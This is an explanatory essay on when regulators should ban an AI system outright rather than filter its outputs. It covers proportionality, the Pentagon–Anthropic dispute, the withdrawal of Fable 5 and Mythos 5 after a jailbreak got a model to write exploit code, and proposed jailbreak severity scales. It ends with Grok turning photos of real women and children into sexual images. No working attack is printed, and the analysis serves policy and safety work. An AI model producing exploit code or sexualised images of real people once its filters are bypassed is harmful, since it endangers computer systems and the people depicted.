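# When to ban a whole AI system rather than filter its outputs

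## The range of restrictions, from one blocked answer to a banned system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots answer requests from millions of people, and a small share of the answers does harm, for example by giving a wrong dose of a medicine, faking a photograph of a real person, or helping someone break into a company's network. Regulators, courts and governments can respond in two broad ways. They can target the harmful answers, usually with an output filter, which is software that checks requests or answers and blocks those it rates as harmful while the system stays in use. Or they can impose a system-level ban, which is an order or decision that makes a whole model or service unavailable, temporarily or permanently, in one place or everywhere. The model is the trained program and the service is the product through which people use it, so one model can run in several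 services.

Choosing between a filter and a ban is hard because the same program produces both lawful and harmful answers. A recall of faulty heaters removes only faulty heaters, but switching off a chatbot over a few hundred dangerous answers in a week also ends the translation, code correction and homework help that made up nearly all of its output. This loss of lawful use is called collateral blocking. A filter avoids most of it but leaves residual harm, the harm the filter fails to prevent. An authority must therefore accept some collateral blocking or some residual harm, and decide what pattern of misconduct justifies collateral blocking.

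### Six restrictions

Several measures lie between a filter and a ban. The list below orders the options roughly by how much lawful use each takes away.

1. Blocking an output. In 2025 Claude, the chatbot of the US company Anthropic, refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).
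2. Removing a feature. A company switches off the image editor in its chatbot and leaves the text chat running.
3. Closing the system to a group of users. At the end of June 2026 Anthropic reopened Mythos 5, its most powerful model, only to US organisations with the federal government's approval, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).
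4. Suspending the service in a country. ChatGPT, the chatbot of the US company OpenAI, went offline in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 after an order from the Italian data protection authority.
5. Withdrawing the model. Earlier in June 2026 Anthropic had cut access to Mythos 5 and a sister model, Fable 5, after a US government order on national security grounds, as the German broadcaster DW reported.
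6. Banning a category of system by law. The European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that score people on their social behaviour and expose them to unjustified disadvantage as a result, whoever makes the system.

Suspending a system in a country, withdrawing a model and banning a category by statute all count as system-level bans. The order is only rough, because closing a system to one group is as total as a ban for the people it shuts out. An authority can also ask for one measure and get another. According to DW, the government had told Anthropic to block the two models for foreign nationals, and a withdrawal followed.

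Authorities often move along this range as breaches continue, from warning to fine to suspension to loss of licence, a practice lawyers call graduated sanctions. This makes sense where each breach is tolerable and the concern is that the company will keep committing them. It works badly where a single failure could be catastrophic, because the strictest measures come only after repeated breaches.

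### How a filter works and how it errs

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) describes two places to put a filter. A prompt filter checks the user's request before it reaches the model, and either discards it or passes it on. An output filter checks the finished answer together with the request, and blocks the answer if it looks harmful. The output filter has more information to work with, which matters because an innocent-looking question can draw a dangerous answer. A prompt filter also has to use less compute than the model. If it were just as capable, the operator might as well use it in place of the model, and would then need something to check the filter. It also has to let ordinary requests through, because a filter that rejects everything prevents harm but makes the system useless.

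Filters are one layer among several. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers in the commercial version of Claude: training that steers the model towards human values, safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers agree to. Only the safeguards are a filter in the sense used here. A refusal that a user sees may come from the training instead.

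A filter can miss harm, or it can block a lawful or harmless request, which is a false positive. Most filters give each text a score for how likely it is to be harmful, and the operator chooses the score at which blocking begins. For example, a parent with a toddler and a person with bad intentions may use exactly the same words to ask which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. If the filter has only those words to go on, it will give both requests the same score, so any cut-off blocks both or allows both. With any given filter, a stricter cut-off therefore reduces misses but increases false positives. Because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, even a low rate of false positives affects many people.

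The CDC's trouble with Claude probably involved false positives. An agency that studies outbreaks presumably asks questions about pathogens that would look alarming if they came from a stranger, and the CDC was using the general commercial model rather than the version Anthropic makes for government. Anthropic then worked with its partners to allow uses that suited the agency's mission. Knowing who is asking can prevent some false positives that no cut-off would prevent.

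A better filter also eases the trade-off between blocking misuse and refusing legitimate requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on filters for Claude, tested one version on 5,000 real conversations and found that it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the filter added at most 19 false positives in that sample. It also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), compares four designs by how many serious holes testers found per thousand attempts to get round each filter, and by how often each one refused real users in its first week of service. The design built for everyday use had the fewest holes per thousand attempts and needed the least computing. The paper calls its refusal rate acceptable, but that is the developer's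 judgment, and a hospital that depends on the refused answers might set a different limit.

Ball and colleagues found in theory, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* found in testing, that no filter catches everything. Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026 because its filter could be bypassed. But if one harmful answer that got past a filter were enough for a ban, every chatbot would be banned. The case for a ban must depend on how much harm gets past the filter, how serious that harm is, and whether anything short of a ban would reduce it.

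### Proportionality in four steps

Courts in Europe, Canada and many other places already use a test called proportionality to decide whether a restriction is justified. The restriction must have a legitimate aim, help to achieve it, go no further than necessary, and not do more harm than good.

Fennel, a hypothetical chatbot, gives ten million answers a week in one country on cooking, cleaning and minor ailments, and includes a calculator for medicine doses. The health regulator discovers that about 400 answers a week state doses that could put a child in hospital, and considers suspending Fennel nationwide.

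The aim is to keep children from being poisoned, and nobody will dispute it. Most bans pass this step. Those that fail tend to have a hidden purpose behind the official one, such as punishing a critic.

Suspension would end Fennel's wrong doses. Some parents would instead get a wrong dose from another chatbot or an old forum post, but the regulator has to show only that suspension contributes to the aim, and it very likely does.

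To show that suspension is necessary, the regulator has to compare it with milder measures, such as requiring a filter on questions about doses or having the company remove the calculator. A milder measure rules out a harsher one only if it protects people about as well. Suppose removing the calculator cuts dangerous answers from 400 a week to ten. Suspension would then be very hard to defend. But if the only alternative is a filter that cuts them to 250, the regulator can fairly argue that the filter is not an adequate substitute.

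If nothing milder works, the last step is to weigh the 400 dangerous answers against the ten million. That ratio, one in 25,000, does little to decide the question, because the answer also depends on how much harm results. Most people would give up the recipes if the wrong doses sent three children to hospital every week, but the case for a ban is much weaker if nearly every parent checks the packet first and no child has been harmed. The value of the lawful answers also matters, as does whether people can get them elsewhere. A suspension that lasts until the company repairs the fault does far less damage than a permanent one, so the regulator may be able to justify only the temporary suspension.

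### Severability

The outcome for Fennel at the necessity step depended on whether the company could remove the calculator and keep the rest of the system working. Being able to remove a harmful function this way is called severability, a term from contract and statutory law, where a court can strike out one invalid clause and leave the others in force.

The calculator is a separate tool with its own switch, so the company can turn it off separately. But if Fennel gives the same wrong doses in ordinary conversation whenever a parent describes a feverish child, removing the calculator changes little. The regulator can still ask for a filter, but parents describe fevers in many different ways, and a filter strict enough to catch them all would also block much of Fennel's harmless health advice. If the filter fails too, suspension is the only option left. Whether a restriction is legally necessary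 therefore depends mostly on what engineers can remove from the system.

In the Anthropic litigation, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that engineers cannot update a Claude model as they would conventional software, and that the company has to train a new model to replace the old one. Engineers therefore cannot simply remove an unwanted ability from a model. The filters, features and account rules around the model are much easier to change. Harms that come from a feature will therefore tend to be separable from the rest of the system, but harms that come from a general ability will not. Skill at finding security flaws is a difficult case because people need it both to repair flaws and to exploit them.

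The company usually knows far more than the authority about whether a harmful function can be removed from its system, and it has reason to be careful about what it claims. If it insists that the function cannot be removed, it concedes that milder measures will fail. If it promises to remove the function and the harm continues, the authority can cite the broken promise when it next argues that a ban is necessary.

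### When the state is a customer

When the state stops its own staff from using a system, it is mostly choosing a supplier, as any employer may. Unlike the earlier restrictions, which forbid other people to use a system, this one leaves the public's access intact. It causes almost no collateral blocking, and the state does not have to show that the system has harmed anyone.

On 26 October 2026, Sweden's Government Offices, which comprise the prime minister's office and the ministries, barred staff from the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026). The reason was data protection rather than bad answers. Some employees had been using the services without any agreement between the government and the providers on protecting the information they typed in, according to Il Post's *Il governo svedese ha bloccato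 l'accesso ad alcuni servizi di intelligenza artificiale* (2026). Staff who try to open either service are now redirected to Microsoft's Copilot, which the government had approved after a risk assessment and extra security measures.

The block also applies more to the service than to the model. Some employees can still use ChatGPT and Claude through an internal platform called Intric, according to InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026), which relays reports from Swedish public radio and television. The Swedish tax agency has a similar block. The Government Offices had earlier blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. The Norwegian and Danish parliaments also stopped its use on their own equipment, according to a Swedish MP's written question to the defence minister, Riksdagen's *Kinesisk AI-tjänst inom svensk statsförvaltning*. None of these decisions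 prevented people from using the same chatbots at home.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a much harder case, because the government went well beyond choosing a supplier. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. From autumn 2025 the department pressed for terms that allowed all lawful uses, and on 26 February 2026 Anthropic publicly refused. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no firm doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

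Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In April 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation challenged there. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. That balance is easy to strike for a purchasing decision, but harder for a ban on public use, which would also affect millions of users.

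On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. It agreed that the department may choose any AI vendor it likes, but found that the whole set of measures was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. American courts give the government more room to act on what its employees and contractors say than on what the public says, since an employer has work to get done. The court refused that extra room here because it considered a permanent bar across all agencies, together with a boycott among private firms, an exercise of sovereign power rather than a contracting decision. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported the boycott.

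The court also faulted the department on a point very close to the necessity step. The procurement law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, requires the department to find in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" and to tell Congress which alternatives it considered. The department made the finding in boilerplate language, but the court saw nothing in the record to suggest that anyone had weighed an alternative. The department could have removed Claude from its systems through ordinary procurement, and Anthropic had offered to help.

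A month later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion, upholding the exclusion of Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported the ruling on 25 September, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority read the law to cover the risk that any person might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had argued that it cannot switch off a model already in the department's hands. The majority answered that the company still shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever.

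The majority was lenient about milder measures, holding that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than examine every possible use of Claude by every contractor. This decided the question of severability in favour of the ban. Sorting the risky uses from the safe ones would have taken time and money, and the court did not require the department to do it. A customer can perhaps rely on that reasoning, but a regulator suspending Fennel could not, because the necessity step would then mean very little.

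Judge Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a supplier's open enforcement of its contract terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings conflict only in part, because they apply laws that define the risk differently. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law. The courts disagreed about why the government acted. The California court saw punishment for speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority saw a customer rejecting a supplier over a contract term it considered essential. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,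 judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

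## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: models withdrawn over a filter bypass

In June 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon's designation in court, the US Commerce Department used export controls against the company's two newest models. Unlike the designation, this step affected the public, and no customer could use Fable 5 for eighteen days. The department acted because of a flaw in a filter, so the case is a direct test of whether such a flaw can justify withdrawing the whole system.

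### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company says the model is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the best human experts. It therefore gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. It released Fable 5 to the general public with filters on risky topics. When a filter blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on the day of release.

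The government knew the release was coming. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that officials did not object. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

On the Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak, a prompting method that bypasses a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

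Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. A formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5, three days after its release.

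### An export order that shut out Americans too

Lutnick told Anthropic that, "until further notice", it must apply for a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", according to the text published by Bloomberg (2026). The restriction took effect at once and covered people abroad, foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. He had not ordered a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running.

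American users were therefore collateral blocking. The order restricted access by nationality, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it could not exclude only foreigners on short notice. Longer notice might have spared some American users.

The legal basis was new and rather weak. Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. He also relied on a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But he applied that rule to every foreign person in every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

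It is also doubtful whether using a chatbot counts as an export, since a user abroad receives replies but never the model itself. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote access to cloud software as outside export control, and a bill to extend its powers to remote access was still before Congress. The department could argue that a foreign laboratory might put enough questions to Fable 5 to train a copy from the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this argument unconvincing, because the export rules do not treat showing a foreigner compiled software as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

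An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. This means no other agency had to check whether a milder measure would be enough.

### Whether Anthropic refused to fix the fault

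David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the government's account on Saturday 13 June. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had reported the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei declined, so the administration acted "reluctantly" and would lift the controls once the company had fixed the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) covers his account in detail. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official complained of "recklessness". *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a similar account, in which the department acted when Anthropic did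 not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that the first call contained only the demand to pull the model. The disagreement matters because it concerns whether the government tried a milder measure first. In Sacks's account, it offered one and the company turned it down, which is the usual reason for moving to a harsher one. The source's account implies that the government began with the harshest measure it had. Both accounts may be partly true. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei argued in the calls that the bypass was narrow. An official who wanted a quick repair could easily have heard that as a refusal.

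### Whether the fault was serious

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

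Anthropic's later tests supported the comparison. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a stake in the results of these tests. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

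The government could accept all of this and still have an argument. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. Officials also reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop. On this view, the main concern is that the public was using an exceptionally dangerous model whose safeguards outsiders had bypassed in two days, and the few vulnerabilities that Amazon found hardly matter.

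Anthropic's answer depends on how it built the filter, which blocks many probably harmless requests as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak may therefore get requests in this margin past the filter without coming close to unlocking dangerous abilities, and Anthropic said Amazon's finding was of this kind. A universal jailbreak, which opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour, would be far worse, but Anthropic said no one had found one for Fable 5.

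The exploit code is harder to call minor than the rest of the finding. In a list of blocked uses published after the shutdown, Anthropic rated exploit development as high-risk, alongside breaking into systems and escaping from secure environments. It rated finding flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk. So the claim that the whole finding was minor depends much more on the comparison with other models than on the kind of task Fable 5 performed.

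The evidence mostly supports Anthropic's wider warning that the standard would halt every release. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. According to Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5, the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. However, the administration meant to apply its standard only to models at the level of Mythos or above. This is narrower than the standard Anthropic criticised, though every leading company would eventually face it.

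### What remains undisclosed

Lutnick's letter contained no details about the security concern, and Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence. Nolan reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or at the White House's request. The only accounts of Friday's calls come from Sacks and from unnamed sources on both sides.

The most important gap in the public evidence is whether a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected this, but could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. If a hostile state had used it, the residual harm would be actual rather than hypothetical, and the order would be much easier to defend. Without evidence of such use,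 the public case for the ban rests on a report and a refusal that are both disputed.

### A return in two stages

On 26 June Lutnick granted an exemption that let a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. He wrote that the company had made "significant progress" and had committed to work with the government on standards for releases. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

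The model with fewer safeguards thus came back first, which makes sense if the government trusted a list of known users more than it trusted a filter. This also casts doubt on part of the original order. The bypass was a fault in Fable 5's filter, and Mythos 5 gave its partners security abilities by design, so taking it away from them did nothing about the bypass. There was some reason to worry about leaks, because outsiders had used information from a data breach to reach an earlier restricted version of Mythos in April, but that problem would be addressed by better control of accounts rather than by a filter.

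Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing an evaluation of the diversion risks they "now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to actively look for and address security risks. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick also wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. This is a much vaguer condition than fixing the filter bypass. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed adding more partners.

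Anthropic's technical fix was a new classifier, a small AI system that works as a filter, trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only that technique and does not measure how well Fable 5 would resist a new one.

The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish how many more. When it blocks a request, the programmer still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, though usually a weaker one. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that, in Anthropic's tests, found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same exploit code. If those tests are right, the patch hardly changed what an attacker could get from Anthropic's products.

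Filters set this cautiously can often be loosened later. In August Anthropic retuned a separate Fable 5 filter for biology, and in its own tests the new version diverted about 85% fewer requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, including the earlier filter whose failure had led the department to act.

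### What an order to patch would have achieved

Commerce could in principle have left Fable 5 running and told Anthropic to block the reported technique by a fixed date. That would have produced much the same classifier. The ban's only possible added benefits were the protection it gave while the models were off and the pressure it put on the company.

How much protection the withdrawal gave depends on disputed facts. If attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, they lost very little when Fable 5 was withdrawn. But if the bypass gave access to the full abilities of Mythos, as Fox Business reported, attackers could have done real damage with eighteen more days of access, and setting a deadline for a patch instead would have left the bypass usable until the patch arrived.

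Even then, Anthropic had a middle option. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could have sent every request that touched on security there until the new classifier was ready. Programmers would have complained, but everyone else would have kept the model. Someone who can disguise a request from a narrow filter may also be able to disguise it from a broad one, so some risk would have remained. But this option would have reduced the risk with a small fraction of the disruption, and neither Sacks nor Anthropic mentions it in their accounts.

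The pressure had some effect. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also set up round-the-clock monitoring of reported jailbreaks and a programme that lets anyone report a jailbreak of Fable 5. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) contrast that programme with the company's older one for chemical and biological weapons, which accepts only selected researchers and binds them to secrecy. They attribute the difference to outside pressure after the shutdown. Some of the other promises extended work Anthropic had already been doing with the government for nearly two years.

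Bargaining power is still a poor justification for a ban. If a regulator could count the concessions it might extract in a shutdown's favour, almost any shutdown would pass the necessity step. A binding repair order with penalties would also have put pressure on Anthropic. Commerce may have lacked the power to issue one, since the provisions Lutnick cited concern export controls and licences, but that is a reason to give some agency the power.

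The withdrawal did harm beyond the loss of the models' answers. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK were using Fable 5 when it was withdrawn, and the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity that a foreign supplier can cut off. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. On 26 June OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only about 20 organisations approved by the White House, and said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to Steptoe.

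On the public evidence, a repair order with a short deadline and a temporarily wider filter would have protected users nearly as well as the ban did. Proof that a hostile group was already using the bypass would change that judgement, at least for the days it took to fix it.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government were arguing about how serious a jailbreak was without an agreed way to measure it. On 30 June the company outlined a scoring method it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and within days it published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Anthropic describes the scoring as follows.

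1. Assessors score the capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score is 4, for help that matches or greatly speeds up an expert and could have severe consequences. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
2. They score its breadth, meaning how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
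3. They score the ease of weaponisation, meaning how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. They score its discoverability, meaning how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.
5. They add the four scores and convert the total into a provisional level. They may raise that level if it understates the danger, but may not lower it.

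The provisional score is therefore a minimum, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it when a simple sum underrates a jailbreak, such as one that is narrow and hard to use but exposes an unknown critical flaw in very widely used software. They can also raise it if the developer has no quick way to close the hole. The rule against lowering the score stops a company from arguing for a better one afterwards. At the extremes, Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack as CJS-4, and help with a textbook database attack found in common tutorials as CJS-0, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

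The rule that stops the scoring at zero gain has the largest consequences. Under it, the same model behavior can rate as severe or as CJS-0, depending on what other tools can already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would rate as severe because it would have given attackers something extremely valuable. A jailbreak that gets a present-day model to find the same flaw rates CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it and the attacker gains nothing.

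Regulators could conclude from this that a ban justified by a model's unique abilities should expire or come up for review, because competitors will catch up. The moving baseline also means that if several companies release models that help attackers, each can point to the others and score its own jailbreaks at zero while the total harm grows. The scale measures what one jailbreak adds, so it works for deciding whether withdrawing one model would help, but not for deciding whether a whole class of models is too dangerous.

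The CJS scale would have narrowed the argument over Amazon's finding, though not ended it. On Anthropic's evidence, the capability gain was zero, so the finding would have rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Those who believed the bypass opened the full abilities of Mythos would have rated the gain as high. The two sides could have tested this point by running the same tasks on other public models before anyone switched off Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

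The draft is incomplete as a threshold for bans because it does not tie its levels to a government response, and no level triggers the withdrawal of a model. Anthropic says only that it will immediately begin preliminary countermeasures for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks.

### The CNAS proposal

CNAS published its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. They overlap with Anthropic's but do not match them exactly.

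| What assessors measure | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities | Capability gain | Unlocks, which also covers how dangerous the content is |
| How many tasks it works on | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, across all fields |
| How easily others can get or repeat it | Discoverability and ease of weaponisation, scored separately | Diffusion |
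| Whether it holds up over long conversations and automated tasks | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that yields one forbidden answer is a smaller problem than one that keeps working while the model carries out a long task by itself, and an attack on a company's network usually takes many steps. However, CNAS has no stop rule and no method for combining the four axes into one score, so two assessors could agree on every axis and still disagree about what to do.

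CNAS sets out a series of escalating responses, which the CJS scale lacks. The developer would first patch the jailbreak, then make broader corrections to its safeguards, then limit access to users who have verified their identity, and finally cut off public access. Governments can also protect likely targets, for instance by strengthening the security of systems the jailbreak might help people attack. CNAS wants higher risk to bring a stronger and faster response, but it does not say which scores should lead to which step. In June, the order restricting Fable 5 came about a day after Amazon's call.

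The proposals also differ on who assesses jailbreaks. CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. That cross-industry comparison was the central issue in the Fable 5 dispute, and under this plan neither the accused company nor the department that wants to act would make it alone.

### Who should do the scoring

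A developer wrote the first draft of the CJS scale after a government had shut down its product over a jailbreak, and on the developer's own evidence the draft would give that jailbreak the lowest rating. This does not make the scale wrong, and the reasoning behind the stop rule is sound, but it matters who does the assessment. The ban on lowering a score protects only the final total, so a company that wants a mild result can get one earlier by judging that the capability gain is zero.

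Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who work on testing AI safeguards, welcome the scale but warn that companies have reason to understate the severity of the jailbreaks they grade, since they like to advertise models that withstood outside testing. They propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count the case in published statistics. In the longer term, they want the grading done by an independent clearinghouse modelled on the body that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

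Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) criticises Anthropic's draft by comparing it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. US agencies long set repair deadlines by those ratings, but the federal cybersecurity agency has since replaced them with a method that also considers whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. The newsletter's author, who helped found a competing scale at the security organisation OWASP, thinks the draft has the same weakness as the old ratings because it leaves out where the model is running. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot is an emergency in a model that can operate a company's live systems unsupervised. An authority that considered this would often have reason to suspend one service and leave the model available in others.

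## Grok: countries that blocked the chatbot and authorities that did not

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own website and phone apps. It also works inside X, the social network Musk owns, where users can write to the @grok account or have Grok edit a picture they come across. In the winter of 2025–26 people used it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok. India, the UK and the European Union left it running and pursued the company, and in March 2026 a Dutch court prohibited only the harmful use of the image function. The harm was public and plainly serious, so the argument was mostly about the remedy, whereas the two sides in the Fable 5 case argued about whether the fault was serious at all.

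### Three million images in eleven days

On or around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could use Grok to edit images posted on the platform, according to Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026). Users needed only a picture and a short instruction. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes users having Grok alter images of children to undress them, put them in sexual positions and sometimes show them being physically hurt.

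Most later accounts repeat an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made and posted to X from 29 December to 8 January inclusive. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of these (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It also identified 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, The New York Times (2026) reported. Applied to all 4.6 million images, those shares give about three million sexualised images, including 23,338 that appear to depict children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converted this to 190 sexualised images a minute, and one of a child every 41 seconds.

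The figure for children is an estimate, though people often quote it as a count. It is based on 101 images, so even if CCDH classified every image correctly, sampling error means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. "Sexualised" is a broad label that includes adults in swimwear. The researchers looked at finished images, so they could not tell from the sample how many of the adults were real people who had not consented.

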